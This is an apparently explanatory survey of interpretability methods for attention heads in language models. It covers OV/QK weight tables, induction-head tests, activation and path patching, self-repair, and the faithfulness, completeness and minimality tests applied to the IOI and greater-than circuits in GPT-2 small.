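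In a model with one layer and no MLPs, multiplying a head's QK and OV matrices by the embedding and unembedding matrices gives a complete table for each. The QK table has a score for every pair of a reading token and an earlier token, and the OV table shows how attending to any token changes the logit of every possible output token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. The tables can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to look for. For example, if one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because what it writes depends on "keep", not on whether the current word is "in" or "at". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in their one-layer models.

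Wang and colleagues used the OV circuit to compute a copy score for the Name Mover Heads. They took the model's state at a name after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by a head's OV matrix as if the head attended only to that name, and converted the result into logits. The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which the name ranked among the top five tokens. All three Name Mover Heads scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They reversed the sign of the matrix for the Negative Name Mover Heads, which scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

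This score is the best IOI evidence that involves no intervention, because it tests names in general and has a baseline. But it assumes that the head attends to the name, and it uses the state after the first MLP layer, whereas a head in layer 9 reads a state that many more components have changed. It also covers only names, so a head could score 95% and do something else on most inputs.

Elhage and colleagues summarised a head's copying using the eigenvalues of its OV table. An eigenvector is a mix of tokens that the table maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. A positive eigenvalue means that attending to the mix raises the logits of the same mix. Their score is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values, so a head with only positive eigenvalues scores 1. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying.

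Elhage and colleagues warned that a matrix can pass the eigenvalue test without copying, as a two-token example shows. Suppose attending to token 1 lowers both tokens' logits by 1, while attending to token 2 raises token 1's logit by 5 and its own by 4. Both eigenvalues are positive (about 2.62 and 0.38), so the head gets a perfect score, even though token 1 lowers its own logit and token 2 raises token 1's logit more than its own. Elhage and colleagues still treated positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying because such cases seem unlikely in practice, and the score agreed with what they saw when they inspected the tables.

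Weight analysis gets much harder in larger models, where MLP layers come between the heads and the number of routes through the model grows quickly. Bugs in the code can also make the analysis wrong. Elhage and colleagues later reported that a bug in their library had affected a diagram of which heads feed into which in a two-layer model. The corrected diagram showed more connections, and two of the induction heads relied on an additional earlier head.

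### The test on repeated random tokens

Community researchers reported induction heads more readily than any other type of head, partly because there is a standard test for them. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text and the current token is "A", an induction head attends to the earlier "B" and raises the logit of "B". In the small models that Elhage and colleagues studied, this takes two heads. A head in the first layer copies each token's identity to the next position, so the position of "B" contains the information that "A" came before it. A head in the second layer uses that information to attend to "B".

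*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behavior on a random sequence of tokens that then repeats, because tracing the weights was too complicated in large models. The tokens are random because in ordinary text a head might attend to "B" just because "B" often follows "A". The head must meet two criteria. Prefix matching is measured by the head's average attention to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current one, and a perfect head scores 1. Copying is measured by how much the head's output raises that token's logit.

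Wang and colleagues ran the test on GPT-2 small with 100 random tokens repeated once. Heads 5.5 and 6.9, which they had labelled induction heads in the IOI circuit, were among the five highest scorers for prefix matching. Later work often tests only prefix matching. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) repeated 50 random tokens four times and found that about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B scored 0.3 or more, with some as high as 0.98. It left out copying because many unrelated heads also copy. That is reasonable for finding candidates, but copying is the only part of the test that measures a head's output, so a head that attends to the right token and then lowers its logit would pass.

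Scoring well on random tokens is weak evidence of what a head does on ordinary text. *Some common confusion about induction heads*, a forum post, pointed out that Name Mover Heads 9.6 and 9.9 are in the top 10% of GPT-2 small's heads on both scores. They are induction heads by the behavioural definition, but they do a different job in the IOI circuit from heads 5.5 and 6.9. The post suggested that some heads do complicated things with real text and fall back on induction when random tokens leave nothing else useful to do. It also objected that people often cite the two-head mechanism from small models when their only evidence is the behavioural test.

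The test also misses heads. In the comments, the post's author reported that REMIX had found heads in GPT-2 small that depend heavily on distant context but score low on the induction measure. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) found few heads, if any, that matter both for copying random tokens and for copying the later tokens of a multi-token concept. Searching for copying heads with random tokens alone would therefore probably miss most of those that copy whole concepts.

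In an early replication, Adam Scherlis of Redwood tested how well the standard descriptions of attention heads account for their effect on a model's loss. He replaced the attention scores of heads in two-layer models with idealised ones and compared the resulting loss with the loss after removing the head. Perfect previous-token attention recovered 99% of the difference for the previous-token head. For the induction head, attending only to exact matches and the first token recovered about 65%, and adding matches on two tokens in a row recovered another 10%. A simple account of induction recovered only 35% of the loss when Redwood later tested it with causal scrubbing.

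The Duplicate Token Heads also passed a check on random tokens, where they attended strongly to an earlier copy of the current token. But Wang and colleagues did not analyze how these heads' weights compare tokens, or whether their OV matrix copies information about position. For the induction heads, they left out the weight analyses of copying and of the link to the previous-token heads. They describe these as "additional checks that we omitted due to time constraints", so for both groups the paper relied on attention patterns and interventions.

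### A head with several jobs

A MATS team mentored by Nanda and Lee Sharkey tested whether one label can describe an attention head. They studied head 1.4 in a four-layer model without MLPs, trained on web text and code. In earlier work on a circuit that completes Python docstrings, this head had looked like a previous-token head in one part of the prompt and an induction head in another.

The team collected about 5 million rows of the head's attention from 5,000 training prompts, each row showing where one token attends. They assigned a row to a behaviour if that behaviour accounted for at least 95% of the row's attention. Attending to the last few tokens was the most common, followed by attending to the markers at the start and end of the text and by rows that fitted no category. The current token did not determine the behaviour. For two common line-break tokens in code, about 87% of rows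 fitted no category, and the team believed most of these attended to an earlier line break with deeper indentation.

They then wrote prompts for three behaviours and, at the position where each behaviour should matter, disabled the head by making it attend only to the start of the text.

| What the head attends to | Prompts | Right token ranked first (normal / disabled) | Average probability of right token (normal / disabled) |
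|---|---|---|---|
| The token after an earlier copy (induction) | 120 | 93% / 25% | 0.28 / 0.09 |
| An earlier line break with deeper indentation | 50 | 100% / 4% | 0.55 / 0.11 |
| The last few tokens | 50 | 100% / 80% | 0.87 / 0.40 |

Disabling the head at other positions made little difference. A researcher who started with any one of these prompt sets could have labelled the head, confirmed the label by ablation and still been wrong about most of its attention. The head matters for all three behaviours, so the mistake is treating one of them as its function.

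The team built the prompts to elicit each behaviour, so the results don't show how often the head matters in ordinary text. They also made little progress in explaining how one set of weights produces all three behaviours. But their complaint that researchers often name heads after what they do on one narrow task applies to the IOI circuit, whose heads were named for what they did on 15 sentence templates.

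## Activation patching and path patching: causal tests on parts of a model

Attention patterns, output attribution and weights can suggest what a head does, but they can't show whether the model's answer would change if the head did something else. Activation patching tests this by running the model on one prompt, overwriting one internal activation with its value from another prompt, and checking how the output changes. Miller and Neo used it to show that a single neuron mattered for predicting "an", and most of the evidence for the IOI circuit comes from path patching, a refinement of the method.

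### The three runs

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the standard procedure as three runs of the model. The first run uses the clean prompt, and the researcher stores the activations. The second uses the corrupted prompt. The third repeats the corrupted prompt but replaces one component's activation with the stored clean value. If this restores the clean answer, that component was carrying something the answer depends on.

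For the IOI task, the clean prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" gives a corrupted prompt whose right answer is John. The researcher keeps measuring the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" (LD) in all three runs, and calculates how much of the lost difference the patch brought back:

share restored = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

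Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on the corrupted one, and copying in one head's clean output raises the corrupted run to −0.7. The head has restored 2.8 of the 7.0 gap, or 40%. If another head's clean output instead lowers the corrupted run to −4.2, its share is −10%, so it pushes against the right answer. The heads' shares need not add up to 100%, because their effects can overlap.

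Every patch needs its own run, so testing each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads at each of the sentence's 14 tokens takes 2,016 runs for one pair of prompts. Attribution patching approximates the results with less compute. It multiplies the difference between a component's clean and corrupted activations by the slope of the output with respect to that activation. According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), this takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all the components. The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation, so researchers still have to confirm the important results with real patches.

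### Restoring a signal and destroying it

Researchers can copy activations from the clean run into the corrupted run to restore a signal, or from the corrupted run into the clean run to destroy it. The two directions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same head.

Suppose two heads both signal that John is the repeated name, and either signal is enough. Restoring one head in the corrupted run brings back the whole logit difference, while destroying one in the clean run leaves it unchanged. If the model instead needs both signals, restoring one head has no effect, while destroying either removes the behaviour. Restoration therefore tests whether a component is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, and destruction tests whether it is necessary. Restoration alone will miss parts that work only in combination, and destruction alone will miss parts that have a substitute.

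Sufficiency here is a weak claim, because the corrupted prompt still supplies everything that the two prompts share. A head late in the chain can also restore a great deal because its output already contains the work of earlier heads. In the extreme case, copying the entire residual stream after the last layer restores 100% on any task, and the researcher learns nothing from it. A finding of necessity depends on the value the researcher puts in place of the original. Zhang and Nanda tested only restoration and left the comparison with destruction to later work.

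### Noise, metrics and windows

Zhang and Nanda's main finding was that seemingly minor choices change which components look important. One such choice is how to corrupt the prompt. A common method adds random noise to the embeddings of the key words, with a spread three times that of the embeddings. The alternative is to swap the key words for similar ones with the same number of tokens, as in the example above. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping wherever possible, because noise gives the model inputs unlike any in its training data.

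In the IOI task, adding noise can distort patching results. On clean prompts, the Name Mover Heads give more than half of their attention to the correct name. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the repeated name for the other one, the heads behaved as usual and attended to the other name. Adding noise instead made the heads split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the S-Inhibition Heads brought back the full logit difference after a swap (a share of 1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). Noise also gave head 0.10 a negative score, although this head helps with the task on clean prompts, where it attends from the second "John" to the first. Noise largely removed that attention pattern.

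Noise can also disrupt something other than what the researcher wants to test. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) looked for the heads in GPT-2 small that use a number's value. They used prompts of the form "The organization estimates that 40-", with various numbers, which the model continues with another number 88.1% of the time. Noise affecting head 5.6 alone cut this share to 82.5%, but giving the head the activation from a prompt with a different number left it at 88.0%. Results for head 6.1 were similar. They suspected that the two heads only help the model recognise that a number is present, which would explain why noise had more effect than a different number.

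Zhang and Nanda advise against using the probability of the right answer as the patching metric, because it can't fall below zero. After they swapped the repeated name, the original answer had a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Negative Name Mover Head 11.10 scored −0.022, which was too close to the average for their cutoff to detect. With the logit difference, which has no such floor, they detected both Negative Name Mover Heads. The logit difference also doesn't change when a head raises the logits of all names equally, so it suits researchers studying the choice between two names.

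A third choice is how many layers to patch at once. In an influential study of factual recall, Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) restored several neighbouring MLP layers together and found a sharp peak of importance in the middle of GPT-2 XL. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring the layers one at a time and adding up the effects. Using noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, as Meng and colleagues had, they found that joint patching gave a peak 1.40 times as high for windows of 3 layers, 1.75 times for 5 and 1.59 times for 10. Such a peak reflects the joint effect of the window, and each layer in it may have little effect alone. Zhang and Nanda suggest patching single layers first and using a window only when the single-layer effects are small.

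Zhang and Nanda also recommend corrupting different words in turn. When they changed only the repeated name, restoring one head at a time detected one of the three Name Mover Heads, which write the answer. When they changed the other two names instead, almost every method detected all three. They concluded that finding the full IOI circuit had required a more precise tool and a lot of manual inspection.

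### Path patching and the IOI trace

Patching a head's output changes everything that comes after it, so a head that writes the answer and a head that only steers another one can get similar scores. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate them. It measures the effect of one head, the sender, on chosen receivers, which might be the queries of some later heads or the final state from which the model computes its logits. The procedure has five steps:

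1. Run the model on an IOI prompt and on its counterpart with three unrelated names, and store the activations from both.
2. Set the sender to its value on the three-name prompt, and freeze every other head at its value on the IOI prompt.
3. Run the model in this state, letting it recompute the MLP layers.
4. Record what the receivers would have read.
5. Run the IOI prompt once more with these recorded values at the receivers, let everything after them respond normally, and measure the logit difference.

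Because the other heads stay frozen in the third step, the change can reach the receivers only directly or through MLP layers. Wang and colleagues averaged the results over more than 200 pairs of prompts and worked backwards from the output.

With the final state as the receiver, path patching picked out the three Name Mover Heads and the two Negative Name Mover Heads. Wang and colleagues then looked for what makes the Name Mover Heads attend to "Mary", concentrating on their queries. They set the values aside because the heads seemed to just copy names, and the keys because "Mary" comes so early in the sentence that its position probably holds little information about the task. With the queries as receivers, four heads stood out (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10). Patching all four together shifted the Name Mover Heads' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John", and Wang and colleagues named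 the four S-Inhibition Heads.

They then copied in these heads' outputs from sentences that change only the repeated name or only its position. The table gives the logit difference after each patch.

| Information about the repeated name | Original position information | Inverted position information |
|---|---|---|
| Original name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Names swapped | 1.77 | −3.16 |

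The two effects are roughly additive. Position shifts the logit difference by about 2.31 in either direction and the name by about 0.99, and their sum fits the six results with an average error of 7% of the normal logit difference. When both signals are inverted, the model prefers the wrong name nearly as strongly as it had preferred the right one. This is better evidence than a plain ablation, where almost any damage might lower the score, because the patch reverses the model's preference, as the explanation predicts.

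S-Inhibition Heads read from the second "John", so Wang and colleagues next looked for heads that affect the values there and found four. Two, the Duplicate Token Heads, attend back to the first "John". The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend to the word after the first "John" ("went"), as induction heads do. Wang and colleagues then used path patching into the keys at "went" to find the previous-token heads that these two rely on, 4.11 and 2.2.

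A last experiment tested whether the position signal starts with the duplicate-token and induction heads. Replacing these heads' outputs with those from sentences with a different position signal reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-Inhibition Heads did. Using sentences with other names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. The account of what passes between the heads is therefore well supported on these templates, although effects described as "direct" in this trace can pass through MLP layers, whose role Wang and colleagues did not work out.

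### Testing a whole set of paths

Wang and colleagues used path patching to look for important heads. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, also at Redwood, turned it into a way to state and test a complete hypothesis. Each hypothesis is that only certain paths from input to output matter for a behaviour on a given dataset. To test it, they run the model on one input but feed a different input to all the other paths. If the hypothesis is right, the output stays the same.

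In a two-layer model whose layers compute f₀ and then f₁, the output is x + f₀(x) + f₁(x + f₀(x)). The input x appears four times, once for each path through the model. Path patching tests the claim that the second layer ignores the first by replacing only the last x with another input, x′, which gives x + f₀(x) + f₁(x + f₀(x′)). Patching the whole first layer could not test this claim, because it would also change the layer's direct contribution to the output.

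They measure the average size of the difference between the patched and original outputs, which they call the average unexplained effect. To get the proportion explained, they divide this by the average size of the difference when they replace the input on every path, and subtract the result from 1. If the average unexplained effect is 0.2 and replacing every input gives 0.8, the hypothesis explains 75%. Averaging sizes prevents errors in opposite directions on different texts from canceling.

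They applied this to induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs, measuring the model's loss on ordinary web text. Here 0% corresponds to claiming that the two induction heads don't matter.

| Paths that the hypothesis treats as important | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| The textbook mechanism: a previous-token head supplies the keys, and queries and values come straight from the tokens | 28.2% |
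| Also what other first-layer heads write about the relevant tokens | 48.6% |
| Also matches on up to three tokens in a row | 55.2% |
| Also one head's habit of repeating tokens that appeared earlier, without a match | 73.5% |

The last addition to the hypothesis came from looking at where the patched model did worse than the original, often on a word such as "Newport" that had already appeared in the text. This addition raised the score, but a hypothesis that counts every path as important scores 100% by definition, so a higher score is informative only if the list of paths stays short.

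The test also measures sufficiency, so a hypothesis can score perfectly while leaving out components that contribute in the intact model. In an example from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, several identical components decide an answer by majority vote, and a hypothesis that includes any majority of them gets a perfect score. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also warn that paths that matter little on the tested text may matter on other text.

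### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty when they checked whether they had found all the heads that write the answer. They disabled all three Name Mover Heads at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching with those heads disabled, they found other heads writing the correct name. They called the eight strongest of these Backup Name Mover Heads, and four of them behave much like the originals. The Negative Name Mover Heads also opposed the answer less, and head 10.7 even began to support it. Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favors models that still work without them.

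McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a person plays, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. For each layer they compared the direct effect, which output attribution measures, with the total effect, which is the change in the logit of the model's top answer when later layers can respond. They expected the total effect to be at least as large, because breaking a layer should also harm the layers that use its output, but in most layers it was smaller.

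After the damage, later attention layers contributed more, and late MLP layers, which normally push the top answer down, did so less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Disabling one part at a time understates its importance when later components compensate. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the right answer's logit, and later components make up 70% of the loss when a researcher disables it. The logit falls by only 0.6, so the head looks less important than one that adds 0.8 and has no backup. The backup heads may look useless, because they add little while the main head is working. Path patching into the final state avoids the problem because it freezes the other heads, so they can't compensate. This is how Wang and colleagues could find the Name Mover Heads. With receivers in the middle of the model, later heads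 can compensate again.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that self-repair is too irregular to correct every ablation result for 70% repair. They replaced the output of individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of training text, and repeated the experiment in other models. They define self-repair as the change in the right token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, later parts have repaired 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed repair on average, usually incomplete. On individual tokens the amount varied enormously, and sometimes the model did better without the head. For some heads, the direct effect was almost no help in predicting the effect of an ablation.

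Part of the repair comes from how the model scales its final state, not from later heads or neurons. Before computing logits, the model divides that state by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the state smaller, so the model divides by less and the remaining contributions to the logits grow. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and the division now leaves the rest 2% larger. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5, or −0.21, instead of −0.5. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this effect. They also found that setting a head's output to zero can distort the size of the state especially badly, and in one case it raised the correct token's logit although the head had been helping. That is a reason to prefer replacing a head's output with its value on other text.

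A large direct effect with a small total effect doesn't always mean self-repair. McGrath and colleagues point out that later layers may erase what a component writes whether or not anyone intervenes, as with head 0.2 in the four-layer model that Janiak and colleagues studied. In that case the small total effect is accurate, because the component's contribution never reached the output. Self-repair calls for the opposite conclusion, and a researcher can tell the two cases apart only by checking what later components do in the intact model.

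Erasure seems to be common in newer models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in ordinary runs of five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer wrote. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, where −1 would mean exact opposites. When they doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer could write in the same direction as the missing part, which resembles self-repair. GPT-2 doesn't show this reversal, so researchers who learned from GPT-2 how far to trust an attribution or an ablation may need to reassess this for the newer models.

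### Patching a single direction

Researchers who think features are directions often want to patch only one direction and leave the rest of an activation unchanged. They take the activations on prompts A and B, project each onto a unit vector v, and move B's activation along v until its projection matches A's. If the projections are p_A and p_B, the patched activation is B's activation plus (p_A − p_B)v. Some methods search for the direction whose patch has the strongest intended effect on the output.

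Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching along a direction can succeed even when the model doesn't use that direction to carry the feature. Makelov and Lange did the work in SERI MATS. An activation of two numbers is enough to illustrate their argument. Suppose the first number differs between prompts A and B, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read the second number, but it is 0 on both prompts. The activation is (1, 0) on A and (−1, 0) on B. Replacing B's whole activation with A's gives (1, 0), and the output doesn't change because the second number is still 0.

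Now suppose the researcher patches along the diagonal, v = (0.71, 0.71). A's activation has a component of 0.71 along v and B's has −0.71, so the patch adds 1.41 times v, which is (1, 1), and B's activation becomes (0, 1). The first number differs between the prompts, but later layers don't read it. The patch uses that difference to change the second number, which was 0 in both prompts and which later layers do read. The output can therefore change as though B's feature had taken A's value, even though patching either number alone has no effect. The patched activation is also at right angles to both of the originals.

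MLP layers have many directions in which this illusion can arise. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer, but the layer writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 independent directions among the neurons have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues found an example in the IOI task. Their search produced a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to carry the position of the names, although the layer contributed almost nothing to the circuit. Patching can also give correct results. They found a direction for the same position information in the residual stream, and confirmed with further experiments on the mechanism that the model uses it. They consider the residual stream less prone to the illusion.

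Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to the word "illusion". Atticus Geiger had helped develop the search method in question. They argued that the definition is too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it, and that the cases found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. They still credited Makelov and colleagues' paper with moving the field forward.

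The two-number example illustrates the dispute over the definition. The second number equals the measurement along (0.71, 0.71) minus the measurement along (0.71, −0.71), divided by 1.41. Both measurements are 0.71 on A and −0.71 on B. On this description, each diagonal carries the feature and affects the output, and the two effects cancel in the intact model. The arithmetic is the same whether the model has two real signals that cancel or no signal there at all. Makelov and colleagues accept that the signals could be real. But their results suggest that almost every MLP layer between two communicating components would then contain such a pair, which they find implausible.

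A successful patch along a direction doesn't by itself show that the intact model uses that direction. Patching the whole component as well is an easy check. If patching the direction has an effect but patching the whole component doesn't, the difference needs an explanation. The check isn't conclusive, because self-repair can also make a component that matters appear to have no effect.

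## Whole-circuit tests: faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Patching mostly tests parts one at a time or in small groups, which can't show whether a whole circuit accounts for a behaviour. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed faithfulness, completeness and minimality as criteria for whole circuits.

All three tests require running the circuit by itself. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on an IOI sentence and replaced the output of every attention head outside the circuit with its average over three-name sentences. They averaged within each template, because a given position may hold a verb in one template and a name in another. Replacing the outputs with zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the usual average. Their circuit lists heads at particular token positions, and its 26 heads make up 1.1% of all pairs of head and token position.

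In their notation, M is the full model, C is the circuit, and F is the average logit difference over many sentences. C \ K is the circuit with a further set of heads K disabled, and M \ K is the full model with only K disabled.

### Faithfulness

A circuit is faithful if |F(M) − F(C)| is small. For the IOI circuit, the full model's logit difference F(M) is 3.56 and the gap is 0.46, so the circuit keeps 87% of the logit difference, or about 3.10. At a logit difference of 3.56, the right name is 35 times as probable as the wrong one, and at 3.10 it is 22 times as probable.

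The definition includes no threshold for the gap. It also compares two averages, so errors in opposite directions cancel. If the model scores 3 on each of two sentences and the circuit scores 5 on one and 1 on the other, the gap is zero.

The 87% figure is less certain than it looks. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues list the circuit's logit difference before and after they remove particular heads, and they give 2.62 for the intact circuit. That is 74% of the full model's 3.56, which would leave about a quarter of the behaviour unexplained.

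### Completeness

A faithful circuit can omit half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, that share no parts and can each produce the answer alone. If the model scores 3.5 and C₁ alone also scores 3.5, then C₁ is perfectly faithful, although the model uses C₂ as well.

The completeness criterion is meant to catch this. For every subset K of the circuit, the incompleteness score |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small, so the circuit and the model should still match after losing the same parts. In the example, if K is the whole of C₁, the circuit has nothing left and scores 0, while the model still has C₂ and scores 3.5, so the incompleteness score is 3.5. The Backup Name Mover Heads make this a practical concern. A circuit without them can look faithful until the researcher disables the regular Name Mover Heads in both the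 circuit and the model, after which the model still performs the task but the circuit fails.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues sampled them in three ways. They drew ten subsets at random, removed one class of heads at a time, and ran a greedy search that builds K one head at a time. At each step, the search draws ten of the remaining heads at random and adds the one that most increases the score. The pseudocode in the appendix uses a slightly different rule, picking the head whose removal most changes the circuit's own score.

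The random subsets and the classes all gave small incompleteness scores, but the greedy search found subsets with scores of up to 3.09. After losing the same few heads, the circuit and the model differed by almost as much as the model's entire preference for the right name, which was 3.56. The search covered only a tiny share of the subsets, so the worst case may be larger.

One of these subsets contained two Name Mover Heads, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Others also mixed several classes of head, so the authors couldn't tell what the circuit was missing. This is the test that the circuit failed, as they acknowledged in the paper's introduction.

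They also tested a baseline circuit half the size of the full one. It had the Name Mover, S-Inhibition and previous-token heads, two induction heads and two Duplicate Token Heads, but no backup or negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, which they called comparable to the full circuit's 0.46, although it is clearly smaller. A researcher judging by faithfulness alone would have preferred this circuit, even though it omits two classes of heads.

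Part of the reason is probably that the negative heads lower the correct name's score. In the appendix, removing both heads raises the full circuit's logit difference from 2.62 to 4.07. A researcher can therefore bring a circuit closer to the model's score by leaving out heads that the model uses.

Removing random subsets or classes of heads showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete, because the full model did much better than the circuit once both had lost the same heads. Under greedy search, however, the two circuits had similarly large incompleteness scores. The evidence that the larger circuit is more complete therefore comes from the less demanding tests.

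### Minimality

A researcher could pass the first two tests by calling the entire model a circuit, so minimality requires every part to be needed. For each head v in the circuit, there should be some set K of other heads in the circuit for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large. That is, removing v should change the score substantially once K has been removed. The definition includes K because circuits can contain redundant parts. In the example of two parallel circuits, removing a part of C₁ changes nothing while C₂ is intact, but it destroys the behaviour once C₂ is removed.

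Wang and colleagues chose a suitable K for each head. The table shows six of their results.

| Head | Already removed (K) | Logit difference before and after removing the head | Change as a share of 3.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9, Name Mover | Nothing | 2.62 → 2.26 | 10% |
| 9.6, Name Mover | The other two Name Movers | 1.91 → 2.11 | 6% |
| 10.7, Negative Name Mover | The other Negative Name Mover | 3.13 → 4.07 | 26% |
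| 5.9, induction | Both Negative Name Movers | 4.07 → 3.33 | 21% |
| 7.3, S-Inhibition | The other three S-Inhibition Heads | 0.43 → 0.24 | 5% |
| 9.0, Backup Name Mover | Other name movers and the negative heads | 0.45 → 0.41 | 1% |

Every head passed the minimality test, but a small effect was enough to pass. Two of the Backup Name Mover Heads, 9.0 and 11.9, changed the score by only 0.04, and only after most of the other heads that write names had been removed. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that some heads contribute little. They picked the eight backup heads using an arbitrary cutoff and reported that the exact choice made no significant difference to the circuit.

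The score also ignores the direction of the change. Head 9.6 is one of the three heads that supposedly write the answer, yet removing it last *raised* the logit difference, and this counted in its favour. That is reasonable for the negative heads, which are supposed to oppose the answer, but not for a Name Mover Head. Other heads probably compensated for its loss, and the criterion can't distinguish this from the head performing its proposed role.

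### Where the formulas part from their purpose

In a forum post written during the winter 2023–24 MATS programme, Niels and Iván used toy models to show that circuits can satisfy these formulas without having the properties the formulas are meant to capture. One problem is that the criteria overlap. When K is the empty set, the incompleteness score equals the faithfulness gap, so every unfaithful circuit is also incomplete. The completeness test also only removes parts and never checks whether adding one would improve the circuit, though one might expect that to be its main purpose.

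In the main example, node A does the whole task. Two other nodes always output −1 and +1, and the model adds all three outputs, so the constants cancel. If only one constant is present, the answer is wrong and the score is 0.

| Circuit | Score | Complete? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, −1, +1 (the full model) | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| A, +1 | 0 | No | Yes |
| A | 1 | Yes | Yes |

The full model counts as minimal because removing either constant alone makes the answer wrong, even though removing both changes nothing. The second circuit is incomplete, and removing its +1 node makes it complete. The result also depends on how finely the researcher divides the model. If the two constants count as a single node, the full model is no longer minimal, because removing that node has no effect. Niels and Iván recommended testing minimality on groups of nodes as well as single ones.

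The example assumes that disabling a node sets its output to zero. Under the mean ablation used for IOI, a node that always outputs +1 would still output +1, so the problem would disappear. It would return if the two nodes responded in opposite ways to something found in IOI sentences but not in three-name sentences, such as a repeated name. Each node would then look necessary, although together they have no effect on the answer.

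Another of their examples has a backup node that works only when the main node is disabled. A complete circuit must include the backup, and Niels and Iván thought there were arguments for and against this requirement. Researchers can reasonably leave it out if they want to know how the model normally produces an answer, but they need it to predict what will happen after editing the model.

### Prompts designed to mislead the model

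Another way to test an explanation is to use it to predict the model's mistakes. In the IOI account, the model finds the answer by detecting which name occurs twice, so it should struggle when both names do. Wang and colleagues therefore put a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the two clauses. Because any extra sentence might confuse the model, they also tested a control in which the middle sentence mentions John instead.

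| Prompts | Logit difference | Probability of the right name | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI sentences | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence about John | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence about Mary | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The control makes the result convincing. Adding a sentence does no harm by itself, and repeating the wrong name once more even helps slightly, so the damage comes from repeating the right name.

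It is weaker evidence for the circuit. Wang and colleagues pointed out that the prompts are simple enough that someone could have found them without the circuit, given enough effort. The prediction needs only the rule "discard the repeated name", which someone could guess from the model's answers without looking at any heads. The rule also doesn't explain the other 76.6% of cases. If the model only detected repetition, it should have no preference when both names occur twice, yet it usually still picks Mary. Wang and colleagues said they did not fully understand what the model does on these prompts.

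### The greater-than circuit

The same approach produced a circuit for comparing numbers. As part of Redwood's REMIX programme, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 32. Their metric is the total probability of the two-digit years above 32 minus the total probability of the rest, so it ranges from −100% to 100%. GPT-2 small averages 81.7%.

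The corrupted prompts replace the last two digits of the starting year with "01". A component that normally favours years above 32 then favours years above 01, many of which are wrong. The test is demanding because the corrupted parts push the model towards wrong answers, whereas averaged activations mostly remove information.

Hanna and colleagues used path patching to identify seven attention heads and the last four MLP layers. The heads carry the starting year to the end of the sentence, and the MLP layers make later years more likely. To test the circuit, they gave the real prompt only to its paths and the "01" version to everything else. The circuit scored 72.7%, which is 89% of the full model's score (the paper reports 89.5%).

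In this version the seven heads still received their full normal input. The authors then traced the circuit back to the input words, adding the first four MLP layers and three early heads. The extended circuit still scored 71.5%, although they left the heads' queries uncorrupted.

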